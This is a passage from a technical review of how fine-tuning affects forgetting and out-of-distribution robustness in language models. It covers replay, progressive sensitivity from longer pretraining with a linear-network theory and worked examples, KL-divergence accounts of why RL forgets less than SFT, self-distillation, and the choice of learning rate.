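Developers can also mix some pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, so that the loss includes a term for the old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting in both base models and models already trained to follow instructions. Developers who lack the original text can have the model generate a substitute. Some forgetting still remains because a model has limited capacity. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) adds that models forget more when the fine-tuning data are unlike the pretraining data, and that replay helps most in those cases. Mathematics, for example, is unlike the pretraining data, while Wikipedia is similar to it.

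Replay seems to support the overwriting view directly, but Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it also improves performance on the new task, which complicates the interpretation. They trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, keeping the total number of steps fixed. Without replay, a model would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss on instructions, 1.49 times as much on mathematics and 1.09 times as much on code.

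Replay helped larger models too. Llama 3.1 8B was about 33% accurate at choosing actions on websites after ordinary fine-tuning, and replaying general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. Replay also raised accuracy on Basque reasoning questions by up to 2 points. It helped most when the target data had been rare in pretraining, and it helped the small models much less when they had already been pretrained on some of that data.

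Kotha and Liang suggest that fine-tuning is unstable in its first few steps, that replay slightly reduces this instability, and that replay also limits overfitting to a small dataset. Neither explanation requires the model to forget anything, so if replay improves OOD accuracy in an experiment, part of the improvement may come from learning the new task better.

Replay can also preserve old knowledge without preserving robustness. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a small ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of images. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without replay, but only to 63% with it. Replay did not improve the model's effective robustness on CIFAR-10, so in this experiment, forgetting the old task was not the reason the model generalized less well on the new one.

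### Models tuned through their existing output layer

The main objection to applying the 2022 argument to language models is that SFT usually adds no new output layer. It continues to train the layer that already turns features into token probabilities. In the two-layer model, an output layer that starts near its ideal value causes little distortion. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues make this point in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), where they say that the image results are not directly comparable with later work on language models.

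In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on 2 to 128 examples of natural language inference. The models answered "Yes" or "No" through their existing output layer. As the training set grew, the smallest models behaved like RoBERTa: their in-distribution accuracy rose, but their accuracy on HANS, the out-of-distribution test, stayed low. In the larger models, HANS accuracy rose with more data. With only 16 examples, most runs of the three largest models did at least as well on HANS as on the in-distribution test.

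These results depended on which checkpoint the researchers kept. Even fairly small models generalized well when they chose it by HANS accuracy, but only the largest did when they chose it by ID accuracy. The last checkpoint of a run on MNLI typically did badly on HANS, so researchers following ordinary practice would often have missed the checkpoints that generalized well. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 OOD examples were enough to identify them.

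Good results on HANS may not carry over to other tests either. Boglioni and colleagues trained OPT and OLMo 2 models on 128 examples, chose checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, and tested them on seven shifted datasets. The largest OPT model scored 89.0% on MNLI and 86.8% on SNLI, a similar dataset, but only 59.3% on HANS and 48.6% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo 2 model scored 61.5% on HANS and 66.9% on PAWS. Gains on one test came with gains on another in some models but not in others.

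The objection holds against the specific mechanism proposed in the 2022 paper. When Utama and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa through its existing output layer, it still lost OOD accuracy. With a new, randomly initialized output layer instead, the three OOD scores were only 0.3 to 2.8 points lower, so the random layer can explain little of the decline, and shortcuts in the data explain it better.

The broader claim that fine-tuning a language model can make it worse on shifted inputs still holds despite the objection. Mosbach and colleagues used at most 128 training examples, while RoBERTa's largest MNLI set had 1,536, so they did not test their large models with the amounts of data that most strongly support a shortcut. The models in the card game had 7 and 11 billion parameters and kept their original output layers, and the larger model's performance clearly declined after an early peak.

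## The view that longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage

Springer and colleagues argue that how much a given change to the weights harms a base model depends heavily on how long the model was pretrained. As the number of pretraining tokens grows, the base model gets better, but it also loses more when its weights are changed, a trend they call progressive sensitivity. At first, the base model improves enough to make up for the larger loss. Past a token budget they call the inflection point, extra pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

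### Public models at different stages of pretraining

The developers of OLMo-1B published checkpoints from its whole pretraining run. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of them, which had seen between 41 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens. They used three kinds of fine-tuning data:

- Anthropic-HH has about 180,000 instructions, each with an answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. The researchers trained on the preferred answers.
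- TULU is a mixture of instruction datasets, from which they drew 200,000 examples at random.
- LLaVA is a method for teaching a language model to handle images. It first trains an adapter between a vision model and the language model, and then trains the whole model on instructions about images.

The in-distribution (ID) test for the two instruction datasets was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two answers to the same instruction. AlpacaEval normally compares a model with GPT-4, but a 1-billion-parameter model would lose almost every time. Springer and colleagues therefore compared each model with another OLMo-1B that they had fine-tuned on the same data. The scores can rank checkpoints within one experiment but can't be compared with scores from other experiments. For each checkpoint, the researchers tried seven learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and kept the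 one with the best AlpacaEval score.

The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 points lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2 points lower on the science questions of ARC. Scores on PIQA and HellaSwag fell by similar amounts. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining brought it no net benefit. Fine-tuning on TULU also gave worse results once pretraining passed about 2.5 trillion tokens.

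The fall on AlpacaEval differs from forgetting because AlpacaEval tests what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. With LLaVA, by contrast, scores on image benchmarks kept rising with more pretraining, and only some of the out-of-distribution (OOD) text scores fell.

The evidence is weaker than the headline claim. Springer and colleagues tested no OLMo-1B checkpoint between 2.35 and 3.09 trillion tokens, so the whole decline depends on the 3.09-trillion-token checkpoint, which had also reached a lower learning rate than the others. The choice of fine-tuning learning rate adds some uncertainty too. The next rate above $10^{-5}$ in their list is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so a tiny difference in AlpacaEval scores could make them choose a rate five times as high for one checkpoint, and its OOD scores could fall for that reason alone.

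Springer and colleagues also report no catastrophic overtraining when they fine-tuned checkpoints of the larger OLMo-2-7B, pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, in the same way. At 3 trillion tokens, the model had been trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B got worse after about 2,500. If this ratio determines the inflection point, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. But the larger model may instead be harder to damage, and these experiments don't show which explanation is right. Springer and colleagues also note that Isik and colleagues, who studied translation after fine-tuning in 2024, saw no decline from longer pretraining.

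### Adding random noise to the weights

To study the effect under better control, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on C4 web text. They trained each size from scratch six times, on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They concentrate on the 30-million-parameter model, which was trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter, a range that includes OLMo-1B's ratio.

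Before fine-tuning these models, they damaged them at random. They added noise to every weight:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, g^2 \Sigma)$$

Here $\theta$ is the base model's weights and $g$ sets the size of the noise. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely each layer's weights varied at initialization. Layers that started with larger weights get more noise, and each layer gets the same amount at every token budget. Because the noise is random and not tied to any task, any difference in the damage must come from the base models.

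For any fixed $g$, the noise raised perplexity on C4 by more in models with more pretraining. This is progressive sensitivity in its simplest form. The base models' own perplexity fell at the same time, quickly at first and then slowly, so perplexity after the noise followed a U-shaped curve. Some invented numbers show how the curve arises:

| Pretraining tokens | Base perplexity | Rise from noise | Perplexity after noise | After noise half as large |
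|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 40.0 | 1.2 | 41.2 | 40.3 |
| 32 billion | 34.0 | 2.4 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| 64 billion | 31.0 | 4.8 | 35.8 | 32.2 |
| 128 billion | 30.0 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

With the full noise, the model trained on 64 billion tokens is the best. The last column shows the results for half the noise, assuming that damage grows with the square of the noise and so falls to a quarter. In that column, the longest-trained model is the best. The models are equally sensitive in both columns, but halving the noise moves the inflection point beyond the largest budget in the table. Springer and colleagues also found that the inflection point came earlier in their models when the noise was larger.

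The use of perplexity can't explain the growing damage. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so if noise raised every model's loss equally, perplexity would rise less in the better models. It rose more in those models, so the damage measured in loss must have grown even faster.

### Fine-tuning with the learning rate fixed

Fine-tuning changes the weights systematically rather than at random, and it may change them more in some models than in others. To compare changes of about the same size, Springer and colleagues used the same fine-tuning learning rate for every pretraining token budget. They found that the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning was roughly proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on how long pretraining had lasted.

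They fine-tuned on ten datasets, including grade-school mathematics, Python code, film reviews and questions about social situations. They tried 27 learning rates, from $4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-3}$, and trained for up to four epochs. At any given rate, fine-tuning raised C4 perplexity more in models with more pretraining. Higher rates did more damage and moved the inflection point earlier, as larger noise had done. At high enough rates, the longest-trained models ended up with worse C4 perplexity than models with less pretraining, and often with worse perplexity on the fine-tuning task too.

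Even if fine-tuning moves the weights of two models equally far, it might move those of the longer-trained model in a more harmful direction. Equal distances alone therefore wouldn't show that the base models differ in sensitivity. The noise experiment makes a difference in direction less likely to be the whole explanation, because the noise had the same distribution of directions in every model. The fine-tuning experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to random changes.

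### When developers tune the learning rate

In practice, developers tune the learning rate for their task. A longer-trained model may do best with a lower rate, which can offset its greater sensitivity.

A rough calculation shows how far the rate has to fall. For small movements, the damage is approximately

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, S\, m^2$$

where $F$ is the rise in pretraining loss, $S$ is the model's sensitivity and $m$ is the distance that the weights move. Since $m$ is proportional to the learning rate, halving the rate divides the damage by four. Suppose that extra pretraining lowers the base model's loss by 0.05 but triples its sensitivity, and that fine-tuning the earlier model raised its loss by 0.06. The outcome depends on the best learning rate for the longer-trained model:

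| Best rate for the longer-trained model | Rise from fine-tuning | Change in final pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.180 | +0.070 |
| 10% lower | 0.146 | +0.036 |
| 50% lower | 0.045 | −0.065 |

In this example, the rate has to fall by about 22% before the benefit of the extra pretraining offsets its harm. Real models may need a larger cut. Springer and colleagues measured the loss along the path from a base model to its fine-tuned version and found that it rose well above the quadratic approximation. Sharpness describes the loss only very close to the starting weights, so it does not capture all of the damage.

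"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" distinguishes three cases by how the best learning rate for fine-tuning changes as the number of pretraining tokens grows. If the best rate stays constant, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance eventually get worse. If it falls slowly, the decline may be limited to out-of-distribution performance. If it falls quickly, catastrophic overtraining does not occur.

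With the learning rate tuned for each model, longer pretraining eventually raised C4 perplexity for four of the six datasets presented in most detail: mathematics, Python code, film reviews and RTE, a natural language inference task. It raised perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself for RTE and for TREC, in which the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. RTE fits the constant-rate case. The dataset of questions about social situations fits the case of a quickly falling rate, since neither measure got worse. TREC fits none of the three cases, since perplexity rose on the task but not on C4.

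The three cases explain why some datasets show the effect and others don't, but a developer can't use them to predict how the best learning rate will change for a new dataset. To be safe, a developer can use a lower rate than is best for the task. This can delay the inflection point, but the model learns the task less well.

### A network that learns one feature at a time

Springer and colleagues also proved that progressive sensitivity arises in a very simple network. It has two linear layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$, each a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. During pretraining it learns to reproduce a fixed matrix $A$, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors over all the entries:

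$$L_{\text{pre}} = \lVert W_1 W_2 - A \rVert_F^2$$

Like any matrix, $A$ takes $d$ perpendicular input directions to $d$ perpendicular output directions and stretches each by some amount. In the theory, each pair of input and output directions is a feature, and the amount of stretching is its strength. The strengths, from largest to smallest, are $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_d$.

A network that starts with tiny weights learns the strongest feature first, then the next strongest, and so on. Saxe and colleagues and Gidel and colleagues had established this in earlier work on linear networks. The reason is visible in the equation for a single feature. If $a$ is the strength that the network has learned so far, and each layer contributes $\sqrt{a}$, then training in very small steps gives

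$$\frac{da}{dt} = 4a\,(s - a)$$

While $a$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at rate $4s$, so a feature of strength 4 takes about half as long to appear as a feature of strength 2. Growth stops when $a$ reaches $s$.

In the ideal case, the network has fully learned its first $n$ features and none of the others. Its pretraining loss is then the sum of the squared strengths of the features it has not learned. Longer pretraining increases $n$, so it always lowers the base model's loss.

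### How noise turns learning into a cost

Now add independent noise to every weight of both layers, with variance $g^2$. In coordinates that follow the features, the damaged network computes

$$(\sqrt{S_n} + Z_1)(\sqrt{S_n} + Z_2) = S_n + Z_1\sqrt{S_n} + \sqrt{S_n}\,Z_2 + Z_1 Z_2$$

The diagonal matrix $S_n$ holds the $n$ learned strengths, with zeros for the missing features, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the noise. The three noise terms have zero mean and are uncorrelated, so their expected squares simply add to the loss:

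$$\tilde{L}_n = \sum_{i>n} s_i^2 \;+\; 2dg^2 \sum_{i \le n} s_i \;+\; d^3 g^4$$

The first sum is the error from the missing features, and the second is the damage to the learned ones. This damage arises because each layer multiplies the noise in the other by its own weights, which are larger for learned features. The last term comes from the product of the two layers' noise and does not depend on how much the network has learned.

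Learning feature $n$ removes $s_n^2$ from the first sum and adds $2dg^2 s_n$ to the second. The loss after noise therefore changes by

$$\tilde{L}_n - \tilde{L}_{n-1} = (2dg^2 - s_n)\,s_n$$

The benefit of a feature grows with the square of its strength, but its cost grows only in proportion to its strength. Strong features are therefore worth learning in spite of the noise, and weak ones aren't. Take $d = 4$, $g^2 = 0.2$ and strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so that $2dg^2$ is 1.6:

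| Features learned | Loss before noise | Loss after noise | Change from learning the latest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 23.81 | |
| 1 | 5.25 | 14.21 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 13.41 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 14.01 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 14.56 | +0.55 |

The base model improves with every feature it learns, but the damaged model performs best when the network has learned only two. Since the network learns its features in order of strength, every feature it learns after that inflection point makes the damaged model worse.

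Springer and colleagues describe catastrophic overtraining in this setting as inevitable, but their theorem holds only if the noise is large enough. With $g^2 = 0.05$ in the example, $2dg^2$ falls to 0.4, below the weakest feature's strength, and the damaged model improves with every feature it learns. A realistic task probably has a long tail of ever weaker features. In that case, even slight noise would eventually make further learning harmful, although the inflection point might come long after anyone would stop pretraining.

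### The same argument for fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the theory replaces the noise with a second task. The new target matrix has the same directions as $A$ but different strengths, $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_d$. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from $s_i$ to $f_i$. It leaves the missing features at zero, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, and both weights are zero.

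After fine-tuning, the pretraining loss is

$$L_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{i \le n} (f_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_{i>n} s_i^2$$

The first sum is the damage from fine-tuning. It can only grow as the network learns more features, so the theory always produces progressive sensitivity when the two tasks differ in every feature. Catastrophic overtraining requires more. Learning feature $n$ during pretraining changes the final loss by

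$$(f_n - s_n)^2 - s_n^2 = f_n\,(f_n - 2s_n)$$

This is positive only if $f_n > 2s_n$. Learning a feature during pretraining therefore does harm in the end if the new task makes the feature more than twice as strong as it should be for the old one. (The formal version of the theorem uses a factor of four, which leaves room for approximation errors.)

According to this formula, fine-tuning can cause catastrophic overtraining by exaggerating a feature, but not by erasing one. If fine-tuning reduces a feature to zero, the model is no worse at the old task than one that never learned it. But if pretraining teaches a model to prefer polite phrasing slightly, and fine-tuning makes that preference very strong, the model may predict ordinary web text less well than one that never learned the preference.

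Springer and colleagues also considered a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $\theta$ stands for the product $W_1W_2$ and $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for its value before fine-tuning, the penalty adds $\lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2$ to the fine-tuning loss. Each learned feature then stops partway, at

$$\frac{f_i + \lambda s_i}{1 + \lambda}$$

Learning a feature now does harm only if $f_n > (2 + \lambda)\,s_n$. For pretraining strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and fine-tuning strengths of 5, 3, 2.5 and 2, the pretraining loss is:

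| Features learned | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, no penalty | After fine-tuning, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.50 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.50 | 1.63 |

The penalty moves the inflection point from two features to three and greatly reduces the damage. But it also keeps the loss on the new task at about 1.6 for a network with all four features, which would otherwise reach zero. Lowering the learning rate involves the same compromise between limiting damage and learning the new task. Springer and colleagues did not test whether replay, weight averaging or training the output layer first would give a better compromise.

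### What the theorems assume

In the theory, fine-tuning can change a feature's strength but not its direction. In the card-game experiment of Jin and colleagues, fine-tuning changed the directions and left the strengths almost unchanged. The linear network may still describe how sensitivity can grow, but the rule about doubled strengths is unlikely to apply to language models as stated.

Another assumption is that fine-tuning stops before the network learns any features it missed in pretraining. The weights for these features are tiny but nonzero after pretraining, so they would grow if fine-tuning went on long enough. The formal theorem rules this out by requiring smaller initial weights for longer fine-tuning. Without that condition, a network with little pretraining would eventually move all its features to the new strengths, as a network with long pretraining does, and would lose its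 advantage.

The theorems also cover only the pretraining loss, not accuracy on a shifted version of the fine-tuning task, so they can't explain why OLMo-1B got worse on AlpacaEval or why the small models declined similarly. Without a penalty, the linear network's final loss on the new task is the sum of $f_i^2$ over the missing features. In the example, this loss falls from 44.25 with no features to 19.25, 10.25, 4 and finally 0 as pretraining adds features, so longer pretraining always helps the network learn the new task. One possible explanation for the declines is that real fine-tuning also damages features that the new task depends on, which cannot happen in a linear network whose features all change independently.

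The word "inevitable" therefore applies only to a linear network under these conditions, fine-tuned on a task that more than doubles the strength of every later feature. For language models, the evidence is experimental and includes clear exceptions. Later work also disputes the cause. Rofin and colleagues attribute the effect to learning-rate decay during pretraining, which raises sharpness, and Watts and colleagues reduced forgetting by making the base model less sharp.

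### What sensitivity could mean for dataset size

Springer and colleagues varied the number of pretraining tokens, not the number of fine-tuning examples, so any conclusion about fine-tuning dataset size is an inference. The argument would be that a larger fine-tuning set usually means more gradient steps, which may move the weights further from the base model, and that a sensitive model loses more performance when its weights move the same distance.

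The quadratic approximation shows what to expect if this is right. Take two invented base models. Model A has a pretraining loss of 3.00 and a sensitivity of 1. Model B had much more pretraining, and has a loss of 2.90 and a sensitivity of 4:

| Distance moved in fine-tuning | Final pretraining loss, model A | Final pretraining loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.90 |
| 0.2 (small fine-tuning set) | 3.02 | 2.98 |
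| 0.4 (large fine-tuning set) | 3.08 | 3.22 |

Model B is the better choice for the small fine-tuning set but the worse one for the large set. Progressive sensitivity would then help explain why researchers disagree about the effect of more fine-tuning data, since the same increase could damage one base model but not another.

There is independent evidence that forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) relates forgetting to the number of gradient steps and finds that forgetting rises almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss falls. The formula for forgetting in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* includes the number of fine-tuning tokens and the size of the model. It also accounts for the base model's pretraining loss but has no separate term for sensitivity, so it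 would predict the same damage for two base models of the same size and loss, even if one had become much more fragile.

The weakest part of the inference is the link between dataset size and how far the weights move. Springer and colleagues showed that this distance grows with the learning rate, but not that it grows with the number of examples. In the linear network, the learned features stop changing once they reach their new strengths, so more examples would not move them further. A larger and more varied dataset might also pull the weights in conflicting directions and move them less than many passes over a narrow one. If the developer lowers the learning rate for the longer run, the total movement may not grow.

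Existing results on fine-tuning size don't show whether longer pretraining makes a model easier to damage. Fesser and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a heavily pretrained model, and its OOD accuracy peaked early, as one would expect if the model were sensitive. But they had no version of it with less pretraining for comparison. Qi and colleagues compared different amounts of pretraining and found no clear trend in OOD accuracy, but their models had far fewer pretraining tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B had when it began to get worse.

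A direct test would be to fine-tune checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining on nested sets of, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and record how far the weights moved in each run. If the inference is right, going from the smallest set to the largest should lower out-of-distribution accuracy most in the checkpoints with the most pretraining, and the difference between checkpoints should shrink when the researchers compare runs that moved the weights by the same distance.

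## Two rival views: mismatched training data or badly chosen settings

The same base model can lose a lot of accuracy or almost none depending on how developers fine-tune it, so a fragile base model can't be the whole explanation. Some researchers blame off-policy data, meaning training outputs that a person or another model wrote. Others blame settings such as the learning rate and batch size, which developers usually choose for the new task alone. Most of the evidence for both views comes from tests of retention, which is how well the model still performs on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning.

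### Measuring how far a model's answers have moved

The case against off-policy data rests on a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same possible answers, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. It is large if $q$ gives very little probability to an answer that $p$ gives often. Suppose a base model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and fine-tuning makes "yes" more likely:

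| Tuned model's probability of "yes" | KL(base ‖ tuned) | KL(tuned ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. KL(base ‖ tuned) grows without limit as the tuned model's probability for one of the base model's answers approaches zero, while KL(tuned ‖ base) can't exceed 0.69 in this example. The divergences at each token of an answer add up, so tasks with long answers tend to have larger values.

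In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that how much a model forgets depends on KL(base ‖ tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can measure this divergence without testing the model's old abilities.

### Why learning from its own answers keeps a model close

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it has just sampled, which makes the data on-policy. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The base model gives them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. If training keeps the model's own correct answers in their existing proportions and discards the rest, the tuned model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. If the base model is instead trained on a dataset whose writer always chose B, the tuned model always gives B. Both tuned models are always right, but KL(tuned ‖ base) is 0.22 for the one that learned from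 its own answers and 1.61 for the one that learned from the dataset.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proved that discarding a model's wrong answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. They also proved that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the always-correct model closest to the original, among those the network can represent. The second proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the outcome of a real training run.

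They tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with many combinations of settings. They then compared the best trade-offs that RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. As RL raised accuracy on the new task, the average score on six older benchmarks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and the losses were largest when the new task was mathematics. The RL runs included no explicit penalty for moving away from the base model.

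To study the cause in more detail, they built a much smaller experiment. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct label, so there were many ways to be right. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. With about 500 runs per method, they could compare possible predictors of forgetting by $R^2$, the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for:

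| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, by three measures | 0.34–0.58 |

In the language models, KL(base ‖ tuned) had an $R^2$ of 0.71. This is still a strong relation, but it leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute to noise in their estimates. The weak results for changes in weights also complicate the argument from sensitivity, which measures fine-tuning by how far the weights move.

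Two further tests suggest that how close the training answers are to the model's own output matters more than where they came from. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the base network's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the second test, SFT on answers from a model already trained with RL matched RL's trade-off. If this is right, a fixed dataset does little damage when its answers are close to what the model would have written.

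### Evidence from other models and tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion independently. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic game. For SFT they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For RL they used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several of the model's answers to each prompt. A negative drop in this table means that the average on the other tasks improved:

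| Model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

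RL differs from SFT in several ways besides its use of on-policy data, so the researchers removed those other differences one at a time. RL forgot about as little without its penalty for moving away from the base model as with it, except for Llama on IFEval. A simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers with one another learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. That left on-policy data as the most likely reason RL forgets less than SFT.

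They then varied how closely the training data matched the model's current outputs. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. It still caused severe forgetting when the model generated all the answers before training began, even though the researchers kept only correct ones.

This last result counts against the off-policy explanation. By the proof in *RL's Razor*, a model's own correct answers are the closest possible target to the starting model. Yet when Llama 3.2 1B trained on its own answers to MMLU questions, its divergence from the starting model reached 39, compared with 4 after RL, and its average on the other tasks fell by 34.6 points. The model may have memorised particular answers over two epochs instead of learning the distribution they came from, or the learning rate of $10^{-4}$ may have been too high.

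Chen and colleagues also found a weaker relation between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. For the same Llama model on MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence than SFT on its own answers (48 versus 39) but a smaller drop (28.9 versus 34.6 points). Pooling different tasks may partly explain the weaker correlation. SFT on Countdown produced divergences of roughly 800 to 1,250, probably because they add up over long answers, so it makes little sense to put all three tasks on one scale.

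Chen and colleagues suggest why RL might forget less by treating a model's answers as a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT has to cover every answer in the data, which can take probability from the old hump, while RL can move the new hump without changing the old one. Lambert explains that the two methods minimise a KL divergence in opposite directions, with SFT using samples from the data and RL using samples from the model. In the simulation, SFT lost 12% of its overlap with the old hump at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the new task at 0.01. The researchers tried no other rates for SFT, so one in between might have done better. RL also forgot when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

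### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

RL needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only a set of good examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to get on-policy training from such examples, which they call self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It uses two copies of one model. The teacher sees the question and an expert's answer, and the student sees only the question. Each training step works as follows:

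1. The student writes its own answer to the question.
2. At every token of that answer, both copies give probabilities for the next token. The teacher has the expert's answer in its prompt, so its probabilities reflect what the expert did.
3. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so the teacher improves too, but more smoothly.

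The loss for a question $x$ with expert answer $y^*$ is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the student's answer up to token $t$. Suppose the student has written half of a request to a weather service and gives 30% to the correct next word, while the teacher gives it 90%. The step raises the student's 30%. Where the two already agree, the loss is almost zero and the student hardly changes. If the student has made a mistake, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from that mistake, which an expert's flawless answer can't do.

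The method works only if the teacher is good and close to the original model. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% as the teacher, with the expert's answer in its prompt. The teacher could have simply copied the answer, but its reasoning was also sound in all 50 responses that the researchers read. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary SFT.

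On all three skills the researchers tested (chemistry, tool use and medical questions), models trained with SDFT learned more than those trained with SFT and largely kept their older abilities. SDFT also helped on a shifted version of a trained task. The researchers trained models on questions about natural disasters in 2025, then asked indirect questions that depended on the same facts, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid. The SDFT model answered 98% correctly, compared with 80% for the SFT model.

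To check whether the student has to write its own answers, they also trained it on a fixed set of answers from the same teacher. Training on the fixed set beat ordinary SFT on tool use but fell short of the full method. The comparison with the full method is good evidence for on-policy training, because both used the same teacher.

The researchers estimate that SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which couldn't learn enough from an example in its prompt, and it did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. A weakness of the comparison is that, for each method, the researchers kept the settings with the best validation score on the new task, without considering what abilities the model had lost.

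### The case against badly chosen settings

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a lower learning rate could prevent much of the loss in general abilities while performance on the new task stayed comparable, but they say it doesn't remove the loss in every case.

Lowering the learning rate can considerably reduce how much a model improves on the new task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. They scored each tuned model by how often its answers beat or tied with the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. Ordinary SFT scored 89.0%, but accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 14.3 points. With a small learning rate, the average drop was 0.7 points, but the Galician score was 77.5%. Averaging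 the tuned weights with the original ones, which had worked well for image models, left a drop of 15.1 points.

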